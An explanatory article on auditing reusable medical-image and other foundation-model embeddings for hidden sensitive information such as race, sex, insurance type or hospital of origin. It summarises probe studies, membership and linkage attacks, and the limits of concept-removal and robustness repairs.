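# Auditing reusable AI representations for hidden sensitive information

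## Reused representations and the information they may carry

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which many people then reuse for tasks its makers never planned. Much of that reuse relies on one part of the model, the encoder, which turns an input (an image, a text, a recording) into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding, or representation. Someone who wants to detect a disease or sort letters can work from the embeddings alone, without opening the original files, which saves a good deal of computing. A small classifier can often recover a patient's race from an embedding, even though the embedding seems to protect privacy because no person could read race from four thousand numbers. Auditing an embedding means finding out what such classifiers would recover, preferably before anyone shares it.

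A hospital might want outside groups to use its archive of chest radiographs to build detectors for pneumothorax, a condition in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung may collapse. Image files are bulky and sensitive, so the hospital could run each radiograph through a public encoder and share the embeddings instead. Real releases are similar. *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) provides embeddings of a Boston hospital's archive of more than 370,000 radiographs, with 4,096 numbers per image. For a radiograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, that is one number for every 256 pixels.

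### From an image to a list of numbers

An encoder is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer computes many weighted sums of the brightness of neighbouring pixels and passes each sum through a nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes such as the outline of the heart. The embedding is the list of outputs from a late layer. Training sets the weights, which start out random.

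The developers trained the encoder behind the Boston release on 821,544 radiographs from India and the United States, each labeled normal or abnormal. Uddin and Sellergren (2022) describe the method, supervised contrastive learning, in *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development*. Training changes the weights so that embeddings of images with the same label move closer together and embeddings of images with different labels move apart. The developers then freeze the encoder, so its weights no longer change.

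Even a simple normal-or-abnormal label can teach a model features that are useful for other tasks, because sorting hundreds of thousands of radiographs this way requires features for lung edges, fluid, bone and hardware. Google's *CXR Foundation*, the documentation for a later version that also learned from radiologists' reports, suggests using one embedding to find fractures or pneumothorax, judge image quality, detect devices and discover misplaced tubes. It adds that the model has been validated for only a few of its many potential uses. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) describes another chest encoder, which was used for 40 disease findings and then to estimate cardiovascular risk and mortality. Each of these uses is a downstream task, with a label $Y$ that the recipient wants to predict.

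An embedding loses some information, but not necessarily the information that should be removed for privacy. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) concerns the loss of information about small lesions, which doctors would very much want to keep.

### A small model on top

A recipient who wants a pneumothorax detector collects embeddings of images with known diagnoses and trains a small classifier on them. The classifier computes a score from each embedding, and training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the difference between the scores and the diagnoses until the error stops falling. The encoder stays frozen. An ordinary computer is enough for this training, and sometimes only a few labeled images are needed. Uddin and Sellergren report that tuberculosis models trained on the embeddings of just 45 images were non-inferior to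 radiologists (no worse by more than a set margin) on an external dataset.

The usual measure of such a classifier is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three patients with a pneumothorax score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four patients without one score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The patient at 0.9 outranks all four patients without the condition, the patient at 0.6 outranks three, and the patient at 0.4 outranks two and ties with one, which counts as 2.5. The total is 9.5 out of 12, an AUROC of about 0.79. Perfect ranking gives 1, and a score with no connection to the condition gives 0.5 on average, however rare the condition is. This makes it easy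 to compare a rare attribute with a common one, but the AUROC does not give the number of patients an attacker would flag correctly.

Classifiers divide into linear and nonlinear ones, and a good deal of the evidence turns on the difference. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up:

$$s(E) = w_1E_1 + w_2E_2 + \dots + w_dE_d + b$$

A nonlinear classifier can also let one number's effect on the prediction depend on another number. The common choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes several weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each and combines the results. Collections of decision trees also work, and *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025) used them to compare two chest X-ray encoders.

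An auditor who tries only linear classifiers can find nothing in an embedding that reveals a sensitive attribute completely. Suppose each patient's embedding has two numbers. Patients with the attribute are split evenly between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and patients without it are split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Any linear classifier's scores for the two groups are symmetric around the same midpoint, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every patient with the attribute and −1 for every patient without it, so using the product as the score gives an AUROC of 1.

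### How unintended information gets in

Facts such as race or the make of the scanner get into the representation, even though neither is part of this recipe, because training moves the weights towards whatever lowers the error. The objective has no penalty for private features, and no one has specified in advance which facts should stay out.

A representation trained for a simple task can carry sensitive information that the task doesn't call for. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network to tell men's faces from women's, then trained a second classifier to predict race from the first network's representation. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always choosing the most common race. Gender and race had almost no correlation in the data, so the network was not using race as a stand-in for gender. When they trained the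 first network on faces of only one race, the second classifier's accuracy was still 61% to 62%, depending on the race. The features that separate men from women therefore also separate races absent from the network's training data, and removing an attribute from that data is no protection. Song and Shmatikov point out that the suppression methods of the time all needed a list of the unwanted attributes and training examples that had them.

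Unlike those small networks, which had one narrow task, foundation models often have a much broader one. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) tested five encoders on brain scans. One had been trained to produce similar embeddings for two altered views of the same scan and different embeddings for different scans. Any feature that stays the same across two views of one head but differs between heads would help with that objective, and a person's anatomy fits that description rather well. The embeddings could therefore support identification even if nobody intended them to.

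A sensitive attribute, $S$, is a fact about the person or the source that the embedding should not disclose. Which facts qualify depends on the purpose of the release, not on any property of the encoder. For example, Google lists detecting devices as a use for its embeddings. In the hospital example, one such device is the chest tube, a drain that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Its presence reveals past invasive treatment to people who have permission to study only the diagnosis.

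### Who can see what

The hospital, as custodian, holds the images, diagnoses and sensitive attributes, and decides whether to release the embeddings. An honest recipient sees the embeddings, plus the diagnosis for the images it trains on. The attacker is anyone who tries to infer $S$, or the original input, from the embedding, and may well be one of the recipients. In a scenario from He and colleagues, a participating clinic knows from its records which of its patients had a chest tube. It trains a classifier on their embeddings and applies it to the embeddings of all the other patients. This is the recipient's ordinary procedure with a different label, so the properties that make embeddings convenient for predicting diagnoses also make them convenient for the attack. If the diagnosis is released too, the attacker can also use that, since chest tubes and pneumothorax often occur together.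 Inferring $S$ from the diagnosis alone is called imputation, while conditional leakage is the additional information about $S$ that the embedding provides among patients with the same diagnosis.

Attackers differ in the data and tools they have. The attacker in Bajar and colleagues' paper has the public encoder and a collection of scans, some perhaps of the same people, because patients sometimes go to more than one clinic. In the Boston release, each file includes the identifier of the original image, which lets users link the embedding to other data in the archive. Only credentialed users who sign a data use agreement can do this.

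Whether the embeddings are anonymous depends on which party is considered. Under the public consultation version of *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, custodians should judge anonymity from the position of each relevant party. The same file can therefore be anonymous for a distant university and personal data for a nearby clinic. Under the guidelines, contracts and access controls can help but do not make data anonymous by themselves.

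### Four leaks and two harms

Attackers also differ in what they want to learn. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) proposed an early classification of attacks on text embeddings, partly to counter the reassuring idea that an embedding is "simply a vector of real numbers". It has three kinds of attack, and a fourth is needed to cover work on medical scans.

In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer $S$, such as the presence of a chest tube, the patient's race, or the hospital that made the scan. Song and Raghunathan focus on attackers with only 10 to 50 labelled examples per class, because they consider an attacker with many labels to be doing ordinary supervised learning.

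Representations may also carry information about identity. Bajar and colleagues distinguish linkage, which establishes that two scans belong to the same person, from re-identification, which names that person because one of the scans already has a name attached. Both use the same matching step. With the most revealing of their encoders, on one of two datasets, the closest match to a scan came from the same patient up to 99% of the time.

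Membership inference tests whether a record was in a training set. This alone can harm someone. If an encoder was trained only on patients of a tuberculosis clinic, confirming that a person's record was in the training set effectively reveals a diagnosis. "Training set" can refer to the encoder's data or to the data used to train the recipient's small classifier, depending on the study. Attribute inference and linkage, by contrast, can also work on people whose data was in neither set.

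The last possibility is inversion, which means recovering the input itself. Song and Raghunathan recovered between 50% and 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding.

The leaks can cause a loss of privacy, when someone learns sensitive information about a patient, and they can also cause unfair decisions. A recipient's classifier may rely on traces of age or race in the embedding and miss disease more often in one group, even if nobody ever finds out a patient's age or race. Because these harms arise differently, removing demographic information will not necessarily make patients both harder to single out and more fairly diagnosed.

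Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested that idea on chest radiographs. They trained 200 small classifiers at a time on frozen embeddings, each on a random half of the patients, and measured how well an attacker could tell which patients a given classifier had trained on. Patients whose sex, race or age the embedding encoded most clearly were not the easiest to identify, as they should be if demographic traces expose people. On the first dataset, all 72 comparisons passed an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any link is negligibly small, not just a failure to find one. On the second dataset, 22 of 28 passed, and in the other six, clearer encoding of age went with lower exposure. The recipient's choice of classifier did affect exposure. With one encoder, the membership attack had an AUROC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against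 an MLP after long training, although the two classifiers were about equally good at diagnosis.

Askari and Golnari then erased the demographic information that linear classifiers can use. For an MLP on another encoder's embeddings, the membership attack's score barely changed, from 0.698 to 0.700. The classifier still called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than those in the largest age group, but the gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. This second experiment is the weaker of the two because an MLP could still predict sex from the erased embeddings with an AUROC of 0.794, and the effect of complete removal is unknown. Both experiments also concern membership in the small classifier's training set, not the encoder's. Even so, they suggest that one remedy may not fix both membership leakage and unfairness.

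Audits for different privacy leaks can also give different results on the same embeddings. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) ran several standard checks on embeddings of EEG recordings, which trace the brain's electrical activity. The check for copies of the raw signal found none, and the membership attack was weak to moderate. But a decoder could recover how the signal's power was spread over frequencies, for people absent from the attacker's training data. A custodian who had run only one of the first two checks might have released the embeddings believing they were safe.

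### Three methods and the question of certification

Researchers take three main approaches to this problem. Probing trains small classifiers (probes) on frozen embeddings to test whether they can predict $S$. Adversarial debiasing trains the encoder to do its task while making $S$ hard for a second network to predict. Linear erasure leaves the encoder unchanged and transforms its embeddings so that no linear classifier can predict $S$ better than a constant guess.

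In their usual form, all three need somebody to name $S$ first and supply labels for it. But the hospital does not know which attribute will interest a stranger in five years, or what sort of classifier that stranger will train. A probe's AUROC of 0.5 shows only that this probe, with these labels, did no better than chance. A certificate would be a proved bound, with a stated probability of error, on what any user in a stated class could infer or do. How far anyone can issue one for an embedding intended for new uses is an open question.

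## What probes find in published foundation models

A custodian can start with the attributes that already have labels. Researchers have probed dozens of medical image encoders for attributes such as sex, race or hospital of origin. Probing takes little compute and requires no access to the encoder beyond its output.

### How a probe audit works

To test whether a chest X-ray encoder's embeddings reveal a patient's sex, an auditor could freeze the encoder, run it on X-rays of patients whose sex is on record, and store each embedding with the patient's sex as its label.

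Next the auditor splits the data into training, validation and test groups by patient rather than by image. If three of a woman's radiographs are in the training data and the fourth is in the test data, a probe can get the fourth right by recognising her instead of her sex. This is a realistic worry, given how well Bajar and colleagues could match brain scans of the same person. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a Boston archive with an average of 3.81 images per patient, and put 70% of patients in the training group and 15% in each of the others.

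The auditor then trains a linear probe and at least one nonlinear probe, using the validation patients to choose settings such as the size of the MLP. The auditor computes the AUROC on the test patients only after choosing these settings. The highest AUROC among the probes is the attribute's decodability.

The score also needs an interval, because another sample of patients would have given a slightly different number. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap. The auditor draws patients from the test group at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the AUROC. After a thousand or so repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Here too, the auditor has to sample patients rather than images, because images of the same person are not independent evidence. If the interval includes 0.5, this probe has found no clear sign of the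 attribute, though more patients or a different probe might.

### Chest radiographs

In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), Glocker, Jones and colleagues published the first analysis of this kind for a chest X-ray foundation model, the Google encoder behind the Boston release. They looked for sex and race with statistical tests rather than probes. Google had not published the weights, so they sent radiographs from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, through a programming interface and got embeddings back. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which the embeddings varied most, then tested whether different groups of patients had the same distribution along the first three. Testing four pairs of groups (men and women, and each pairing of Asian, Black and White patients) along three directions made 12 comparisons. Ten showed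 a significant difference, against four for a conventional network trained to detect disease on CheXpert itself.

With 3,000 patients in the comparison, even a modest shift between two groups can be statistically significant, so significance doesn't measure how well an attacker could guess one patient's race. PCA can also miss information that is there, because it looks for the directions with the most variation, and what separates the groups may account for little of that variation. A probe looks directly for whatever separates them. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) plotted embeddings from six encoders along the two main PCA directions, coloured the points by sex, race and age, and saw no clear pattern. Probes trained on the same embeddings could predict all three.

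The table gives the AUROC for a linear probe, then for an MLP. Askari and Golnari tested the two encoders on CheXpert, and Sourget and colleagues tested the six on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston archive. For attributes with more than two groups, Askari and Golnari scored each group against all the others and averaged the results.

| Encoder | Dataset | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | CheXpert | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
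| RAD-DINO | CheXpert | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 0.59 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| BioViL | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | MIMIC-CXR | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | MIMIC-CXR | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.84 |
| CheXzero | MIMIC-CXR | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.78 |
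| CXR-CLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.80 |

MedCLIP best shows why it is useful to train both kinds of probe. Its linear probe scored only 0.59 for sex, which might have led an auditor to conclude that the embeddings hardly reveal it, but the MLP scored 0.94. For several other encoders, the linear probe did as well as the MLP or slightly better. BioViL's linear probe scored 0.45 for race, which is below chance, probably because it learned nothing that carried over to new patients. These scores have no uncertainty intervals, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, so its scores could be lower on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

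Kim and colleagues ran the widest of these surveys, with 24 attributes and 230,697 radiographs from 60,518 patients. Besides age, sex, race and body mass index, they probed for 20 medical conditions recorded as diagnosis codes in the patients' hospital records. Averaged over six encoders, linear probes predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.942 and distinguished Black from White patients with 0.83, though the score for race ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the encoder. Heart failure reached 0.774, as might be expected for a disease that enlarges the heart and fills the lungs with fluid. The probes also weakly predicted smoking history (0.649) and depression (0.588), which few people would expect a chest X-ray to reveal. However, the diagnosis codes are imperfect labels because they undercount depression, and the study counted codes even if a doctor assigned them after the radiograph.

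Probes can also infer attributes that have even less to do with anatomy. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on embeddings from BiomedCLIP and a later version of Google's encoder, using both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, they report that the probes could reliably infer age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance. Insurance type isn't visible in a radiograph, so the probes presumably picked up features correlated with it. Age is an obvious candidate, because Americans generally qualify for the public Medicare programme at 65.

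Santos and colleagues also tried a simple repair in which they ranked the numbers in the embedding by their influence on the probe's prediction, deleted the most influential 10%, 20% or 50%, and trained a new probe on the rest. Even with half the numbers deleted, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the AUROCs for the other attributes hardly changed. The embedding evidently stores the same information many times over, so a custodian can't remove it by deleting a "sex" column.

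A hospital can't assume that an attribute is safe just because its own specialists don't see it in the images. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging tried to identify sex, age and race from 480 radiographs, but a linear probe on a frozen encoder did better.

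### CT scans and encoders trained on ordinary photographs

Probes give similar results on three-dimensional CT scans. In a late-2024 analysis, probes on embeddings of scans from the National Lung Screening Trial predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.998 and age with a typical error of 3.8 years. The AUROC for race was 0.878, but this is hard to interpret because 94% of the sample was White. The score might be much higher or lower in a more mixed population.

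An encoder can pick up such information without medical training. Four of the six encoders in Kim and colleagues' main analysis had learned only from general image collections, mostly everyday photographs. Askari and Golnari included one of the four, DINOv2, as a control. In a separate set of linear probes on CheXpert, it scored 0.98 for sex, 0.76 for race and 0.85 for age, against 0.89, 0.68 and 0.78 for BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. General visual features are apparently enough to reveal these attributes, which fits with Song and Shmatikov's results on faces.

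### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Embeddings of pathology slides can unintentionally reveal which hospital treated a patient. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains with dyes and scans under high magnification. The dyes, staining procedure and scanner affect the image's colour and sharpness, so each hospital's slides look distinctive. An embedding that preserves these differences narrows down who the patient could be. It can also mislead a recipient's classifier if one hospital treats more cases of a certain cancer than another.

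De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public encoders on about 2,000 small patches of slides from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A linear probe identified the correct centre for 93% to 99% of the patches, depending on the encoder, compared with about a quarter for always guessing the most common centre. The same kind of probe identified the correct cancer type for 69% to 83% of the patches, and the centre was easier to predict than the cancer type with all ten encoders.

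The researchers took ten patches from each slide but do not mention keeping patches from the same slide together when they split the data for training and testing. The score may therefore come partly from recognising individual slides, much as a probe can recognise patients. The score for the centre was lower, at 69%, with an eleventh, much smaller encoder built to resist such differences. But that encoder scored only 49% for cancer type, so a low score for an unwanted attribute can simply mean that the embedding is poor.

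De Jong and colleagues also wanted to know which kind of information dominates the embedding, and for this they introduced the robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. They then counted how many of these neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre, and added up both counts over all patches:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

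A score above 1 means that biological information outweighs information about the hospital, and a score below 1 means the reverse. Scores ranged from 0.74 for the encoder Phikon-v2 to 1.2 for Virchow2, the only encoder to score above 1.

This ratio has a weakness, which is that a neighbour with the same cancer type and the same centre counts on both sides and pulls the result towards 1. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built a larger benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. Its version of the index uses only the neighbours that can tell the two influences apart:

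$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also excludes neighbours from the same physical source as the patch from the count. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a patch has 50 neighbours. Of these, 24 share both its cancer type and its centre, 6 share only the type, 16 share only the centre, and 4 share neither. The old ratio is (24 + 6) / (24 + 16) = 0.75, and the new index is 6 / (6 + 16) ≈ 0.27. For the same set of neighbours, an old ratio of 1 corresponds to a new index of 0.5, so an old 0.74 and a new 0.74 are not comparable.

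Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 encoders they tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the encoders' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.692 with the amount of training data. More data seems to help but hasn't solved the problem. Kömen and colleagues' probes also support the earlier result on held-out data. According to HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI*, linear probes could identify the medical centre most patches came from using any of the encoders' embeddings.

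### Repairing the pathology encoders

In 2026, two groups tried to remove the hospital's influence by training the encoders a little further. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. The change is clearest in Phikon-v2. The team clustered its embeddings of lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres and compared the clusters with the known labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. Before the extra training, the clusters' agreement was 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with whether the patch contained cancer. Afterwards, it was 0.01 with the centre and 0.67 with cancer, although the new training data included none of the five centres.

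Filiot and colleagues did not explain how they did it, and their paper had no method section as of September 2026, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). That paper describes an open alternative called SPECTRA, which uses a public collection of tissue prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven scanners, so that each spot appears in 91 versions. In each training step, the encoder receives a patch in one version and has to find the same spot among 900 patches in another version. Because all 900 share one stain and one scanner, the encoder can identify the match only from the tissue. Training adjusts only added weights, which make up under 5% of the encoder's total.

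SPECTRA raised the index for all seven encoders its developers tried, from between 0.47 and 0.86 to between 0.84 and 0.91. The developers also used the index to decide when to stop training, so those gains are somewhat overstated. Performance on most other tasks improved too, but on one set of cancer images it fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 percentage points in those 20. The experiments can't show whether the encoders lost a shortcut that had inflated their earlier scores or lost real biological information.

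A good robustness index doesn't mean that the hospital is hidden. Virchow2 had the best index of de Jong and colleagues' ten encoders, yet the linear probe still identified the medical centre for about 96% of its patches. The index depends on overall similarity between embeddings, where biology can outweigh the hospital, while a probe can rely on whatever small differences between hospitals remain. A custodian who wants to release embeddings from a repaired encoder would therefore need to train new probes for the medical centre.

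### Missing labels and unused information

Each probe score applies to one attribute, one encoder and one group of patients. Scores can change between groups of patients even when the encoder and type of probe stay the same. Askari and Golnari's linear probes on BiomedCLIP embeddings scored 0.89 for sex on CheXpert and 0.94 on another public dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, while the score for age fell from 0.78 to 0.72. A hospital that relies on a published survey is assuming that its patients and scanners are similar enough to those in the survey.

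Missing or incomplete labels are a harder limit. NIH ChestX-ray14 has no race labels, so Askari and Golnari could not probe for race in that dataset, and CheXpert's labels fold Hispanic patients into the other groups. Sourget and colleagues wanted to know which radiographs showed a chest tube, but the available annotations covered only patients with a pneumothorax, so they had to train another network to label everyone else. Researchers cannot score a probe on a fact that nobody recorded or thought of. Given that probes can recover insurance type from a chest X-ray, it would be rash to assume that such facts are absent from the representations.

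A high score also doesn't mean that a recipient's classifier uses the attribute. Kim and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average difference between men's and women's embeddings and retraining linear classifiers for ten findings, such as pneumonia. The classifiers' AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on average, although sex had been the easiest attribute to predict. Doing the same for heart failure, which was harder to predict, lowered AUROC by 0.018. This difference doesn't matter to an attacker, who only needs the information to be present, but it matters much more to someone worried about unfair diagnoses, because a probe's score doesn't show which attributes affect them.

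## What a probe's score shows, tested where the answer is known

The surveys don't establish how far to trust a probe, because nobody knows independently how much a chest X-ray encoder reveals about race. Researchers have therefore tested probes on problems where they know the right answer, usually because they invented the labels or built the data themselves. These tests show that both high and low scores can mislead.

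### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on embeddings from ELMo, a language model that produces an embedding for each word in a sentence. The probes had to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. Hewitt and Liang suspected that a strong probe might use the embedding only to recognise the word and then recall a memorised tag. To test this, they created what they call a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these invented tags in training, so a probe has to memorise each word's tag.

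A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, while an MLP got 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between a probe's two accuracies is its selectivity, which was 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. The MLP's score on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's nearly equal score, because the MLP does almost as well on tags that mean nothing. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, barely raised selectivity.

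*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that a random tag can't be in the embedding. If the embedding identifies the word, it also determines the word's random tag, so a probe that finds the tag is still using information from the embedding. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite ranking.

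A privacy auditor has less reason to worry about selectivity than a linguist does, because an attacker only needs the probe to work on new patients. But random labels are still a good test of the audit's procedure. Memorising helped in Hewitt and Liang's experiment because most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe on radiographs could benefit in the same way by recognising patients who appear in both sets. An auditor can check for this by giving each patient a random label and running the usual procedure. If the test patients are new to the probe, the AUROC should be about 0.5. *Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a clean result, from a task where a network had to track whether a count was odd or even. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, while probes trained on the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

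Accuracy also doesn't show how hard a pattern is for a probe to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on it, Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, and they repeat this with more and more data. The easier the pattern is to learn, the shorter the total message. For one layer of ELMo, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random tags took 515, although the probe's accuracies were fairly close at 97.5% and 91.9%. For the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took a longer message, 302 kilobits against 173. Description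 length is useful in a privacy audit because a short message means a probe can learn from little data, so an attacker with only a few dozen labelled patients, like the attackers Song and Raghunathan had in mind, would probably succeed too.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is another case with a known answer, since its weights are still random and it can't have learned anything about patients. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) probed three brain-scan encoders with the same architecture to predict the site where each scan was made. The first was trained on about 41,000 brain scans, the second on CT scans, and the third not at all. The data came from 546 people at six sites, and Rahbar corrected the score so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

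The deepest layer of the brain-scan encoder scored 0.948 and that of the CT encoder 0.926, while the untrained network scored 0.956. Rahbar then shrank each scan to a block of 12 × 12 × 12 brightness values and gave these 1,728 numbers directly to a probe, which scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex. So a probe can identify a scan's site even at a very coarse resolution, and training had added nothing. The untrained network also matched the trained ones on scans from six other sites. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score, so these differences between patients can't explain much of it. The sites may still differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much patients moved.

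Random weights can produce usable embeddings because a wide random layer computes many different functions of the input, and a linear probe can select among them. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe on a sufficiently wide random layer can predict almost any smooth function of the input. The effect isn't limited to images. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), linear probes for a molecule's drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

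This doesn't make the embeddings any safer to release, since the attacker can identify the site either way. But the untrained network can help the custodian choose a remedy. If its embeddings reveal the site as well as the trained encoder's do, the custodian can't expect to solve the problem by choosing an encoder with different training data, and will have to change the scans or the embeddings.

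### Probes that use the wrong feature

A probe for one attribute can also rely on features of another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the second attribute's features don't improve accuracy. Their proof assumes the best case for the probe, in which the embedding keeps the two attributes' features in separate coordinates and the target attribute's features are enough for perfect accuracy.

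Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first reflecting only pneumothorax and the second only a chest tube. Most patients with a tube are at (1, 1), because they have both, and a few are at (−1, 3). Most patients without a tube are at (−1, −1), and a few are at (1, −3). A probe for the tube could check only whether the second number is positive. It would always be right, and the closest patients would be 1 away from its boundary. A probe that checks whether the sum of the two numbers is positive is also always right, but its closest patients are 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 away. Training that maximizes the gap between the classes therefore produces the second probe, which gives pneumothorax as much weight as the tube. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, tends towards the same solution if it trains long enough on classes that a straight line can separate.

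For a patient at (−1, 0.5), who has a tube and no pneumothorax, the first probe would be right, but the second gets a sum of −0.5 and misses the tube. In general, Kumar and colleagues' proof applies whenever the other attribute's features separate the patients closest to the ideal probe's boundary, even if they don't separate the rest.

To see whether this happens in practice, they built a set of sentences that varied in length and in whether they contained number words such as "fifteen", and they controlled how strongly the two were correlated. They first trained a classifier to detect number words while ignoring length. Then they trained a linear probe for length, deleted the direction it used from the embeddings, and repeated this many times. If the probes had used only length, the number-word classifier would have been unaffected, but its accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing.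 Enough deletions will destroy any embedding, so that final drop is weak evidence by itself. However, the accuracy fell faster when length and number words were more strongly correlated, as the theory predicts.

Real text gave similar results. One task was to tell whether one sentence in a pair contradicts the other, and the attribute to remove was the presence of negation words such as "never". After deletion, the classifier did no better than guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, where the attributes to remove were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation.

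Kumar and colleagues also propose a way to measure the problem. The auditor takes the cases where the usual correlation fails, such as patients with a tube and no pneumothorax, and compares the probe's accuracy on them, $A$, with the accuracy $A^*$ of a probe trained on data without the correlation:

$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|$$

If the clean probe gets 80% of these cases right and the ordinary probe 60%, the score is 0.25. In the synthetic sentences, the length probes came close to the maximum of 1 after some rounds of deletion.

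Correlation also makes it hard to tell when an attribute is gone. If two labels agree in 80% of cases, a probe can get 80% accuracy for one by predicting the other, even from an embedding with no other trace of the first. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can be exactly as accurate on an embedding that still contains the attribute's own features as on one that doesn't. An auditor can tell these two cases apart by probing among patients with the same diagnosis, as a later test on chest radiographs does.

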